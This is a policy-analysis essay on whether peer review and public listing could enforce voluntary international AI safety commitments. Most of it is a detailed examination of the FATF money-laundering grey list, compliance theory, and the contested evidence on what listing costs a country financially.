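# Peer review and public listing as enforcement for international AI commitments

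## Voluntary AI commitments and how reviews or lists might enforce them

Since 2023, companies and governments have made a series of international promises about AI safety, most of them voluntary. No court hears complaints about broken promises, and no treaty body can fine signatories. Peer review and public listing can still put pressure on them. In a peer review, states or firms that have accepted a common standard assess how well one of them meets it. In public listing, the reviewing body publishes the names of those it judges to fall short, or a rating for everyone it has reviewed. Governments already use these methods against money laundering, foreign bribery and tax evasion, and they send experts to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

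Two promises made in Seoul in May 2024 illustrate what reviews or lists might have to enforce. Sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A safety framework is a developer's public policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if a model crosses a set threshold. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), signed by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, affirms a "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI. An outsider can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to say what would count as breaking the declaration.

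Voluntary commitments can lapse with little notice. At an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to let government testers examine their systems before release. Five months later, three of them had reportedly not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Companies also made pledges at the White House in 2023, which they meant to keep only until regulation covered the same issues. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) surveyed the international bodies then working on AI and found early efforts to write norms and standards, but little oversight or certification. Peer review would be one way to fill that gap.

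### What a reviewer can find

The usual definition of peer review comes from a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs dozens of such reviews a year. Pagani, in *Peer Review*, describes the practice as the systematic assessment of one state's performance by other states, to help it improve its policies and meet agreed standards. He treats peer pressure as a related but separate concept, so a friendly, confidential review still counts as peer review.

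Reviewers can check whether a company made a commitment, whether it complied on paper, or whether the commitment was effective, and much confusion about whether reviews "work" comes from mixing these up. If a company signs the Seoul pledge, anyone can confirm that it made the promise. With a little more effort, a reviewer can check that its published framework contains the required parts, which establishes compliance on paper because the company has the policy it said it would have. The hardest thing to establish is whether the framework was effective, meaning that it changed the outcome it was meant to change, for instance by leading the company to hold back a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

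Countries can comply fully with a treaty that fails to achieve its purpose. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the international whaling treaty, whose members kept fully to their catch quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. In other cases, the outcome can't be measured. *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* (Jongen, 2021) points out that one can count a country's prosecutions for foreign bribery, at least where it publishes the figures, but there is no reliable measure of how many bribes its companies still pay. Prosecutions are better evidence than an anti-bribery law, but they don't prove that bribery has declined. A review of AI companies would have the same problem, because the disasters that a safety framework is meant to prevent are rare and the near misses happen in private.

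### How a published judgment could change conduct

If a country or company changes its rules after reviewers publish a critical report on it, the report could have caused the change in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

The gentlest way a review can change policy is through learning. Officials may not know how other countries have solved a problem, and a visiting team can tell them. Delegates to the OECD's bribery reviews told Jongen that they had learned something just by getting several departments together to fill in the questionnaire. If learning is at work, new rules should resemble the reviewers' advice or a neighbour's law, and they should appear even when the report stays confidential. Officials who have served as reviewers might also fix their own country's rules before their turn comes. Comley (2019) considers learning the durable part of peer review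 in *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, a paper published by the Australian Treasury. He thinks pressure rarely works unless a government can be persuaded that the policy serves its own interest.

Embarrassment before peers affects the people who attend the meetings. Jongen surveyed the delegates and staff of the bribery group in 2015, and 76.1 per cent of those who answered thought that it exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely. One delegate told her that they sometimes spent longer negotiating the wording of the press statement than that of the report. Signs of such pressure would include this kind of haggling, reforms that cluster just before a meeting, and change limited to the ministry that attends. Interviewees described the last of these: a justice ministry whose staff had to attend the meetings cooperated, while officials in a finance ministry that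 did not attend felt much less pressure.

Pressure at home depends on voters, journalists or members of parliament using the reviewers' findings against the government. Only 51.4 per cent of Jongen's respondents thought the group was good at mobilising the public. If this pressure works, one would expect press coverage and parliamentary questions that cite the report, reforms that follow publication, and weaker effects in countries without a free press. Similar pressure on an AI company would probably come from legislators and reporters in its home country, and perhaps from its own staff.

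Market enforcement is the pressure that banks, investors, insurers or customers create when they react to a published judgment. People usually have this route in mind when they discuss the lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets and reviews standards against money laundering. It should also be the easiest route to measure, because borrowing costs, capital flows or insurance premiums ought to move around the date of the listing. However, a finance minister who expects investors to flee may push a reform through before any investor acts, so the absence of a market reaction does not prove that the threat had no effect.

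Jongen's percentages warrant some caution. They come from 74 replies, a response rate of 38.5 per cent, and nearly all the respondents take part in the reviews and so have some reason to believe in them. The percentages measure perceived pressure, and Jongen does not claim that this pressure caused reform. Her interviews suggest that exposure and learning achieve little without political will at home.

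### Whether breaches are choices or accidents

International lawyers and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about why parties break promises they made freely, and the answer matters a good deal for what to expect from a review.

Chayes and Chayes think that most breaches are not deliberate. States spend years negotiating a treaty and shape it to suit their interests, and once it is in force, officials follow its rules by habit because they don't have time to keep recalculating the costs and benefits. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that this general tendency to comply is an assumption that no statistic could establish. When a state does fall short, they look for causes such as unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time that big changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer,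 only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report yearly consumption. A group of experts found that the great majority of those that had not reported were developing countries, most of which could not do so without technical help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that such cases are mostly easy ones. What matters for them is the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They work this out with two countries that each start with a 100 per cent tariff and agree to cut it. Write C for what a country gains in each period while both keep the deal, D for what it gains in the period when it cheats, and N for what it gets when the deal has broken down. If the other side answers cheating by abandoning the deal for T periods, and each country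 values the next period at 95 per cent of the present one, then cheating does not pay as long as

D − C ≤ (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^T) × (C − N).

The left side is the one-off profit from cheating, and the right side is the punishment. The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for T = 2 and 19 for a punishment that never ends. As the tariff cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so T has to rise. In their example, a 5 per cent cut needs a threat of only two periods, while even the threat of a permanent breakdown cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but a deeper promise needs a heavier penalty as long as temptation grows faster than benefit.

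The most telling real case that Downs and colleagues discuss concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments instead began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Ports could check for the right certificate and detain a ship that lacked it, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues accept that better information explains part of the improvement, since tanks are much easier to inspect than a discharge at night in mid-ocean. But ports could also back up inspection with detention. Without a harder sanction of this kind, exposure may achieve little. American officials, for example, knew of or suspected some of Japan's breaches of the naval treaty signed in Washington after the First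 World War, and did not respond effectively.

The two views lead to different forecasts for peer review. If Chayes and Chayes are right, reviews should help most where reviewers clarify the rules and help carry them out, weak performers should catch up given time and assistance, and publishing the results should add little. If Downs and colleagues are right, those under review will carry out the easy recommendations and leave the demanding ones, unless a bad verdict has consequences for them, and progress should slip once that threat fades. The views are partly compatible. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep arms treaties of the late Cold War had no provision for enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of this cooperation. Chayes and Chayes accept that some states cheat on purpose.

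It seems to me-free common ground that the obligation itself decides a lot.

A short-staffed ministry may fail to file a report on chemicals because it lacks capacity, whereas a tariff cut or a ban on dumping oil takes money from someone who will look for a way round it. AI commitments include both kinds. The leading developers are rich and can hardly blame a shortage of staff, although the science of measuring AI risk is young and vague pledges leave room for honest disagreement. Publishing a framework costs them little, but delaying a profitable model while rivals release theirs looks much more like a tariff cut, so the argument for a backstop is stronger there.

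### The selection problem

These forecasts are all hard to test because those who undergo a review or are listed already differ from the rest beforehand.

Comparing members of a voluntary review scheme with non-members can greatly overstate its effect, because countries that already favour reform are more likely to join. Suppose that, in a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 50 are keen on a reform and 50 are reluctant. Without any reviews, 80 per cent of the keen countries and 20 per cent of the reluctant ones would pass the necessary law. If 40 keen and 10 reluctant countries join the scheme and the reviews have no effect, 32 keen members and 2 reluctant ones pass the law, or 68 per cent of members. Among the 50 non-members, 8 keen countries and 8 reluctant ones pass it, or 32 per cent. The scheme would appear to have more than doubled the rate of reform despite having no effect.

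Lists, by contrast, target reluctant countries, so a simple comparison with unlisted countries can make listing look harmful even when it works. If a body lists 20 of the reluctant countries and this doubles their rate of reform from 20 to 40 per cent, eight of them pass the law. Of the 80 unlisted countries, 40 keen and 6 reluctant ones pass it, which is 57.5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of the listed countries.

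The solution is to compare countries that were equally keen to comply, but no statistics record keenness. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied this problem in a clause of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which members promise not to restrict everyday foreign payments. Her results suggested that the clause mainly identified governments that would have complied anyway, rather than changing their behaviour. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed both her theory and her findings. They argued that a treaty can both sort governments in this way and change what they do, so evidence of sorting does not rule out a real effect. Their logic is surely right, but the size of the effect still has to be worked out case by case. Comparing one country before and after its review does not fully solve the problem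 either because, as Jongen notes, the country may have already planned the reform, and several bodies often review the same anti-corruption laws at the same time.

Selection also affects which promises governments make. Downs and colleagues describe a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that orchestras with less practice choose easier pieces. Governments likewise choose treaties that are easy for them to comply with. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at its existing level, and its successor, SALT II, left room for the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.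 A country could comply perfectly with either treaty and barely change its plans.

A company could also keep the Seoul pledge without doing anything new if it had already published a safety framework. According to the UK government's announcement, developers were to publish one "unless they have already done so". A high score on that pledge is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would keep one that required them to give up a product launch.

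## The money-laundering grey list: how it works and what listed states changed

The FATF's grey list names countries with weak defences against money laundering. The FATF has 39 members, no standing charter and no legal power over any country, as the political scientist Julia Morse pointed out in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Even so, nearly every country now has the kind of laws it asks for. Many listed countries had no such laws beforehand, so they are a harder test than the companies that already had a safety framework when they promised one in Seoul.

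### From evaluation to list and back

The FATF's standard consists of 40 Recommendations. Governments that follow them criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers, and run an office that collects reports of suspicious payments. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies that evaluate their own members against them.

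In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries read a country's laws and then visit. The team that assessed the United States in 2026 stayed from 9 to 27 March. Its draft went to the plenary, the meeting of all members, which debates each report and adopts the final version. Assessors grade the country's compliance on paper with each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also grade how effectively it achieves each of eleven outcomes, such as stopping criminals from hiding behind companies, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

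The grades then determine how closely the FATF monitors the country. By default, the country reports on its own progress after three years. Weaker grades put it in enhanced follow-up, where experts from other countries check that progress, and the weakest send it to the International Co-operation Review Group, which prepares the lists. The thresholds below come from the FATF's (2024) procedures for its current round of evaluations. Crossing any one of them is enough to trigger the closer monitoring.

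| Grades on | Enhanced follow-up | Review group |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 5 partially compliant, or 1 non-compliant | 15 partially or non-compliant |
| Six core Recommendations | 1 partially compliant | 3 partially or non-compliant |
| Eleven outcomes | 6 moderate, or 1 low | 9 moderate or low, at least 2 of them low; or 6 low |

The six core Recommendations cover the two criminal offences, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record keeping and the reporting of suspicious payments.

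A country with grades this bad can still stay off the list. It first gets an observation period, generally twelve months, to work through the most important actions in its report. If the reviewers agree that it has fully or largely done so, it leaves the process without being listed. Otherwise they draw up a new action plan with deadlines, in consultation with the government, and ask for a high-level political commitment to it. The country goes on the grey list once its government has agreed to the plan and the plenary has adopted it. Governments dread being listed, even though every country on the list has promised to improve.

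If a government refuses to commit or misses most of its deadlines, the FATF may issue a separate public statement asking members to have their banks take extra care with the country. The next step is a call for countermeasures. The black list named only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026, according to the US Treasury notice in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), and the FATF was calling for countermeasures against only Iran and North Korea.

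A country must host a further visit before it can leave the grey list. When the reviewers think that it has finished its plan, at least five of them go there, usually for two days, and meet a minister, officials and private firms. They check that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. The plenary then decides whether to remove the country from the list.

### How the list came about

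The FATF used no lists in its first decade. Its members initially rejected the idea and relied on reviewing one another. In 2000 they began to name "non-cooperative countries and territories", non-members they had judged against their own 25 criteria. The first list, published that June, named 15, among them Russia, Israel, Panama and the Bahamas. Some accounts give 23, which is the total after the FATF added eight more in 2001.

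The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank disliked a procedure in which a group of mostly rich countries judged outsiders who had no say in the rules. They were about to take on anti-money-laundering assessments and wanted a more cooperative approach. In 2002 the FATF agreed not to start another round of listing, and in October 2006 it removed the last country, Myanmar, from the list.

The present lists date from February 2010, after the G20 governments asked for them. This time, states were listed on the basis of the same evaluations that members undergo, and members could be listed too, as Greece was on the first grey list. The wording was also gentler. Most of the names appeared under a heading about improving global compliance, and Morse thinks that members chose such wording partly to avoid the political cost of openly sanctioning other states.

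### Laws against terrorist financing

Morse's main evidence concerns laws that make it a crime to fund terrorists. Fewer than ten countries had one in 2001. Weeks after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council issued a legally binding order for all states to pass such laws. Many did, but with large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had what Morse counts as a strong law. By 2015 more than 100 did. So the binding order achieved rather little in eight years, and the big increase came in the years when a body with no power to bind states began publishing the names of countries that fell short.

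That timing is suggestive, but many other things happened in those years, so Morse compares listed countries with the rest. In 2009, about 20 per cent of the countries that were never listed already had a strong law, while none of the countries that were later listed had one. But after that, almost all listed countries passed a strong law within 60 months, while a country that the FATF had not listed had roughly a 25 per cent chance of doing so. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer than some listed countries.

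She also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. The two statements are consistent if "eight times" refers to the rate of adoption at any given moment. After 60 months, 75 per cent of unlisted countries still had no strong law. At eight times the rate, the share without one would be 0.75^8, or about 10 per cent, so about 90 per cent of listed countries would have passed one.

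In her article on the same research, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) attributes the effect to market enforcement. Regulators fine banks that misjudge which customers are risky, and banks can easily add a published list of countries to their risk models. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, although researchers dispute how much money listing costs. The countries that depended most on cross-border banking changed their laws fastest, which suggests that pressure from banks drove the changes, rather than learning or embarrassment.

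Listed countries reformed faster than the others, even though selection should have made them look slower. General pressure, such as alarm about Islamic State after 2014, could explain why laws spread everywhere, but not why they spread so much faster among listed countries.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss. A listed government gets a detailed plan and expert advice as well as a damaged reputation, so part of the effect may come from help rather than fear. Listed countries also report to the FATF several times as often as others, so any count of laws based on its reports will pick up their new statutes sooner. The direction of Morse's finding therefore seems secure, but the figure of eight is less reliable. A sharper test would compare countries just above the referral threshold with countries just below it, since a difference of one bad grade should be close to chance.

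### South Africa and Pakistan

South Africa changed its laws before it was listed, so measuring the list's effect from the date of listing would miss those changes. The FATF adopted its evaluation of the country in June 2021, rating it partially compliant or worse on half of the 40 Recommendations and no higher than moderate on any of the eleven outcomes. During the observation period, Parliament passed two statutes, which the president signed in December 2022. One amended five laws, chiefly to make companies and trusts record who really owns them. The other widened the country's terrorism offences.

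The FATF put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023, with an action plan of 22 items. Few items called for new legislation. South Africa had to show a sustained rise in investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering, in requests to other countries for evidence, and in seizures of criminal assets. By February 2025 it had completed 20 items, and the remaining two concerned the investigation and prosecution of complex money laundering and terrorist financing. The FATF accepted those as complete in June, sent a team in July, and took South Africa off the list on 24 October 2025. Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso came off on the same day, according to Interfax's *FATF leaves Russia's status unchanged* (2025).

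Parliament changed the law within 18 months under the threat of listing alone, while prosecutors took far longer. A study that compared the country before and after February 2023 would miss the threat's effect on the law.

In South Africa, the National Treasury coordinated the work. Finance ministries take the lead when lenders are the audience, though they barely felt the OECD's bribery reviews. Big companies supported the Treasury, and their lobby, Business Leadership South Africa, had commissioned a study of the likely damage from listing before the FATF decided. Morse found similar support in other countries, where banking associations lobbied their own governments for stricter rules, which banks seldom do. South Africa also faced pressure from a judicial inquiry into the looting of state companies under former president Jacob Zuma, which finished its work in 2022 and called for prosecutions.

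Pakistan spent longer on the list, from June 2018 to October 2022, and received 27 action items and later seven more. Its best-known prosecution was of Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, which India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. The authorities had detained and released him several times before. In February 2020, a few days before a plenary, a court in Lahore convicted him in a terrorist-financing case, and the timing was probably not a coincidence.

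However, Pakistan had already come off the grey list once, in February 2015, and was back on it three years later. Bolivia, Kenya and Nepal were on the 2010 list, left it in 2013 or 2014, and appear again in the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (June 2026). These relapses fit the argument of Downs and colleagues, but they may be less damning than they look, because the FATF only began grading effectiveness systematically in its fourth round, after 2013. A country could pass the first time on its laws and fail the second time on how well they worked, without having repealed any of them.

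### Whether criminals launder less

Morse acknowledges that the FATF's goal was not simply more laws, and that nobody knows how much money criminals launder. She can measure terrorist attacks, and finds that they are fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law, but she warns that a worried government may be doing many other things at the same time. No comparable data exist for laundering. The FATF has begun to look at how much criminal money countries freeze and seize, which is better evidence than the number of laws they pass, though seizures can rise because the police improve or because there is more to seize.

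Researchers can at least test whether firms check their customers as they should. The FATF requires firms that set up companies for a fee to establish who their clients are. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman posed as would-be clients and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Some of the invented clients came from low-risk countries, and others looked like corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. The firms did not ask for proper identification in 48 per cent of their replies, and in 22 per cent they asked for none at all. Reminding firms of the international rules made them no more likely to comply, and offering extra money for discretion made them much less likely to.

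Firms in tax havens did better than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Small offshore centres had been a main target of the list of 2000, so this may be a sign that pressure works on the places it targets. It may also reflect which firms survive in places that depend on selling companies. The emails went out in the early 2010s, when the present list was new, so they cannot show how much has changed since. They do show that the strength of a country's reputation was a poor indication of what its firms were doing.

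### Who stays off the list

In June 2026 the grey list had 22 jurisdictions, none of them among the FATF's 38 member countries. This does not prove favouritism, because members are mostly rich, have well-staffed ministries, and must pass an evaluation to join. Members have also been listed before. South Africa was, and Turkey was on the list until 2024. During an earlier dispute over Turkey's laws, the FATF also threatened to suspend the country's membership, which it cannot do to non-members.

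The FATF has conceded that the lists burdened poor countries too much. In October 2024 the FATF (2024) announced that, from the new round on, a country with grades bad enough for referral would get priority for review only if it was a member, if the World Bank classed it as high-income, or if its financial sector held more than $10 billion. The poorest states, which the UN calls least developed countries, are left out unless members agree that they pose a significant risk, and those that are included can have two years of observation instead of one. The FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list. Its president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, told ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, that rich countries with strong financial sectors would face a higher standard.

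The reform answers the objection, which Morse reports, that a country with little financial crime, such as Fiji, may have better uses for its officials' time. It should also let researchers compare listed and unlisted countries with similarly poor grades, but not yet, because the countries that joined the list in 2026 were added on the basis of older evaluations. The FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February, then Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in June. It removed Algeria and Namibia in June. In October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

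Russia is the most conspicuous absence from both the grey list and the blacklist. It was on the first list in 2000, came off in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. The other members suspended it on 24 February 2023, exactly a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and the suspension was still in force when the FATF (2026) reported on its June plenary. Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again* reported that, after one October plenary, members only asked all countries to watch for attempts to evade the measures against Russia.

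There is a reasonable argument for leaving Russia off the lists, which exist to flag weak defences against money laundering, not to punish invasions. But the decision rule would protect Russia in any case. The FATF needs the agreement of its whole plenary to issue a public statement against a country, so a few unwilling governments can keep it off the lists whatever the evidence. China and India, both members, have kept up close trade with Russia.

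The FATF published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, an opinion piece on a blog about offshore finance, quotes it at length. The assessors gave the country high or substantial grades on nine of the eleven outcomes, but a low grade, the same as in 2016, for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. Congress had passed a law in 2021 to fix this, and from January 2024 companies had to tell the Treasury who owned them. But a rule of August 2026 permanently exempted domestic companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The assessors estimated that the narrower scheme would cover 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with the 32 million companies in the original plan. The Treasury also intends to delete data on Americans that companies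 have already filed.

None of this brought the United States near the grey list. Referral takes 15 grades of partially compliant or worse, six low outcomes, or nine outcomes that are low or moderate. The United States had ten grades of partially compliant or worse and two low outcomes, so it went into enhanced follow-up, as any other country with those grades would have. If the process is unfair, it is because it counts grades without weighing them. Morse notes that even if only 1 per cent of the money passing through American banks were criminal, the sum would be enormous because the system is so large. A serious gap there counts as one low grade, though it may matter more than 15 failures in a small economy.

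Publicity has not hurt the United States much either. The Treasury had already announced the result in November as international recognition of how effective the American system is, although the trade-press article *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) led with the gaps. In its action plan, the FATF asks the United States to drop the exemption for its own citizens by late 2029. If the government has not done so by then, the FATF (2022) provides for measures that include raising its concerns in public.

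## Whether grey-listing costs a country money

The United States can disregard a bad grade partly because few banks could do without dollars. Smaller countries fear that foreign banks will stop dealing with them. The FATF calls for action only against countries on the black list, so grey-listing does not oblige anyone to refuse a payment. Any loss to a grey-listed country must come from banks and investors choosing to be more careful, and researchers disagree about how much this happens.

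### From a list to a late payment

Most money crosses borders through correspondent banking, in which a bank in one country holds an account for a bank in another. For example, a small bank in Manila with no branch in New York opens an account with a large bank there, which sends and receives dollars on its behalf. The large bank earns fees, but regulators can fine it if it lets criminals' money through. American authorities fined HSBC $1.9 billion in 2012, as Morse notes in *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade* (2019). An account for a small bank in a poor country may earn too little to justify the risk of a fine.

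*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, traces the delays to banks' software. Computers handle most cross-border payments automatically, using a table that sorts countries by risk. Many banks update the table only when the FATF publishes a new list. The software may then hold payments to or from a newly listed country for an employee to check by hand, which is slow and expensive. If an account brings in little business, the bank may prefer to close it.

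Exporters can suffer too. A seller who does not trust a foreign buyer often asks for a letter of credit, a promise from the buyer's bank to pay if the seller meets certain conditions. The seller's own bank usually has to confirm the promise, so the two banks need to deal with each other. Banks finance about a third of world trade with letters of credit and similar products.

The last link in the chain is lobbying for reform, and banks are not the only ones who do it. Morse found that in the Philippines, firms handling money sent home by workers abroad became important advocates of reform. Her chart shows that foreign bank lending to the country changed little when it first joined the grey list but fell sharply later, around the time the FATF threatened to move it to a harsher list. One country's chart is weak evidence, but it suggests that banks may worry more about the harsher list than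 about the grey list itself.

### What the first studies found

The earliest researchers to look for financial damage found hardly any. Kudrle (2009) followed 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007, when the FATF was using its first list. Some lost banking business after being listed and others gained it. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) used annual figures for 126 countries to compare the growth of cross-border banking before and after listing, in listed and unlisted countries. The effect was statistically insignificant in all their regressions, according to a summary by the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris. Farias and de Almeida (2014) looked at stock markets and exchange rates, which ought to react quickly, and found next to no reaction.

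Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used better data, drawn from the monthly records of SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. Listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments, while the number they sent did not change consistently. This fits the idea that foreign banks become wary of customers in listed countries. However, the data measure the number of payments rather than their value, so the same drop would appear if customers combined small transfers into fewer large ones to save on fees.

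Two later estimates are much larger. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows (foreign loans and investment) fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP. Morse's 2019 draft paper on trade has two headline figures. The abstract gives an average fall in exports of 40.9 per cent for the countries where banks are most likely to close accounts, and the introduction gives a 53 per cent fall one year after listing, compared with unlisted countries in the same region. Both export figures are hard to believe as averages, because dozens of countries have been listed and a typical halving of their exports would have been obvious without a regression. Morse had no direct data on trade finance for each country, so she used listing as a stand-in for its loss. She also found that exports fell only in listed countries where sellers have most reason to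 worry about broken contracts. This more modest finding is more plausible, since those are the countries where a letter of credit matters.

### Ten countries or forty-seven

The most commonly cited estimate comes from Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, which uses quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 on what foreign banks had lent to banks in each country. Its regression compares a country's quarters on the list with its quarters off it, controlling for inflation, growth, debt and other conditions. The coefficient on listing was −0.157. Because Morse measured lending in logarithms, this means that lending in listed quarters was about 15 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been (e^−0.157 ≈ 0.855).

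Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, reran Morse's analysis and found a problem in the sample. The data had 3,288 rows, one for each country in each quarter, but the regression dropped every row with a missing value. Many countries do not publish all the figures Morse used as controls, so only 656 rows remained, and the number of listed countries fell from 47 to 10. To find out whether the controls or the missing countries mattered more, Case-Ruchala and Nance broke the regression down in steps.

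| Regression | Rows | Listed countries | Coefficient on listing | Lending in listed quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's controls | 656 | 10 | −0.157 | about 15% lower |
| No controls, same rows | 656 | 10 | −0.148 | about 14% lower |
| No controls, all usable rows | 2,680 | 47 | −0.029 | about 3% lower, not statistically significant |

Removing the controls hardly changes the result, but adding back the missing countries nearly eliminates it. Some of the ten countries had no usable quarters off the list, so there was nothing to compare their listed quarters with. The ten were also unusual, because the missing rows came disproportionately from countries that had borrowed a lot from foreign banks.

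Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that the sample was biased. That is the natural explanation, but the same numbers could also arise if listing hurts countries with weak ties to foreign banks and spares those with strong ones. A sample made up mostly of weakly tied countries would then show an effect, and a complete sample would show a smaller average effect. Under either explanation, the 15 per cent figure can't be generalised to all listed countries.

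They published a longer version in 2024, with data up to 2020 and a newer statistical method. When countries join a list at different times, ordinary regressions can go wrong because they sometimes compare newly listed countries with ones already listed. The newer method compares each group of newly listed countries with countries that were never listed. They found no significant effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

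This null result is weaker than it sounds, because few countries join the list in any one quarter and the estimates are imprecise. For quarterly bank lending, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, which includes Morse's estimate of a 15 per cent fall. The estimate in the last row of the table is much more precise and would rule out a fall that large, but it does not account for recessions or debt crises that happened to coincide with listing. The replication shows that the evidence for a general effect was weak. Case-Ruchala and Nance also argue that the lists have no widespread effect on capital flows, but the intervals are too wide to support that. They did not challenge Morse's other main finding, that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing sooner. Morse does not appear to have published a reply.

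### Why a bank might ignore the list

Case-Ruchala and Nance also asked people in the business how banks judge risk. One head of compliance named lists from the US Treasury, the European Union, the Bank of England and the United Nations, and said he could go on. Banks also buy detailed information on individual customers. The founder of one company that sells it pulled up a large oil and gas firm on his screen, with the people connected to it and some of their associates. A warning about an entire country is crude by comparison. Thirteen of the world's biggest banks have written a standard questionnaire for checking correspondent banks, and none of its 107 questions is about whether a country is on the FATF's lists.

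These interviews make the null result easier to understand, but there were only a handful, and several were with people who sell customer data and have an obvious reason to think country lists are crude. The interviewees also said that regulators expect a bank's screening software to include the FATF's list. Case-Ruchala and Nance suspect that this is mostly box-ticking, but it can still hold up a payment. Detailed checks also cost money, so a bank may well run them on a large oil company but judge a small bank in a poor country by its location.

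### Looking at the quarter of publication

Lagarda and Verastegui think that earlier researchers disagreed partly because annual figures combine the months before and after a listing. If a country joins the list at the start of October and its inflows immediately fall by 8 per cent, its figure for the whole year falls by only 2 per cent, which an ordinary swing in interest rates could hide. Officials have a fair idea of what the report will contain once the assessors have finished their visit, and banks may hear of it. If some banks pull back before the listing, the "before" period already includes part of the loss, which makes the problem worse.

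Lagarda and Verastegui therefore used quarterly data. Their capital flow data cover 86 countries from 2000 to 2024, and 45 of those countries had been on a list at some point. They also had records of payment messages between banks from 2010 to 2017.

The first method measures how much inflows in the one to three quarters on either side of the listing differed, on average, from the country's normal level and from other countries at the same time. An algorithm chose the control variables, keeping those that helped to predict either the flows or the listing, so the researchers had less freedom to pick controls that gave a striking answer. Inflows in that window were lower by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP.

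The second method measures the sudden drop in inflows at listing. It fits one trend line to the quarters before listing and another to the quarters from listing onwards, and takes the gap between them at the time of listing. Bank inflows dropped by 1.25 per cent of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 1.43 per cent. The drops were somewhat larger when Lagarda and Verastegui measured them from the first public announcement instead, which suggests that some banks reacted early. When countries left the list, only about 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows came back at once, perhaps because a closed correspondent account takes time to replace.

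For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the range of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent means $325 million to $650 million less coming in each quarter. The IMF paper's 7.6 per cent would mean $1.9 billion less a quarter, three to six times as much. None of these sums is lost income. A country that receives $325 million less in foreign loans also has $325 million less to repay, so it loses what it would have earned by using the money.

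Lagarda and Verastegui also put the total annual cost at about 0.65 to 1.1 per cent of GDP. This figure adds lost inflows to extra outflows and averages the sum over all the years in the data, including those when the countries were off the list. In the capital-flow data, listed quarters account for only about 23 per cent of these countries' GDP. A country listed for a whole year would lose more than this average if the effect lasted all year. Nobody knows whether it does, because the estimates cover only the quarters close to the listing date.

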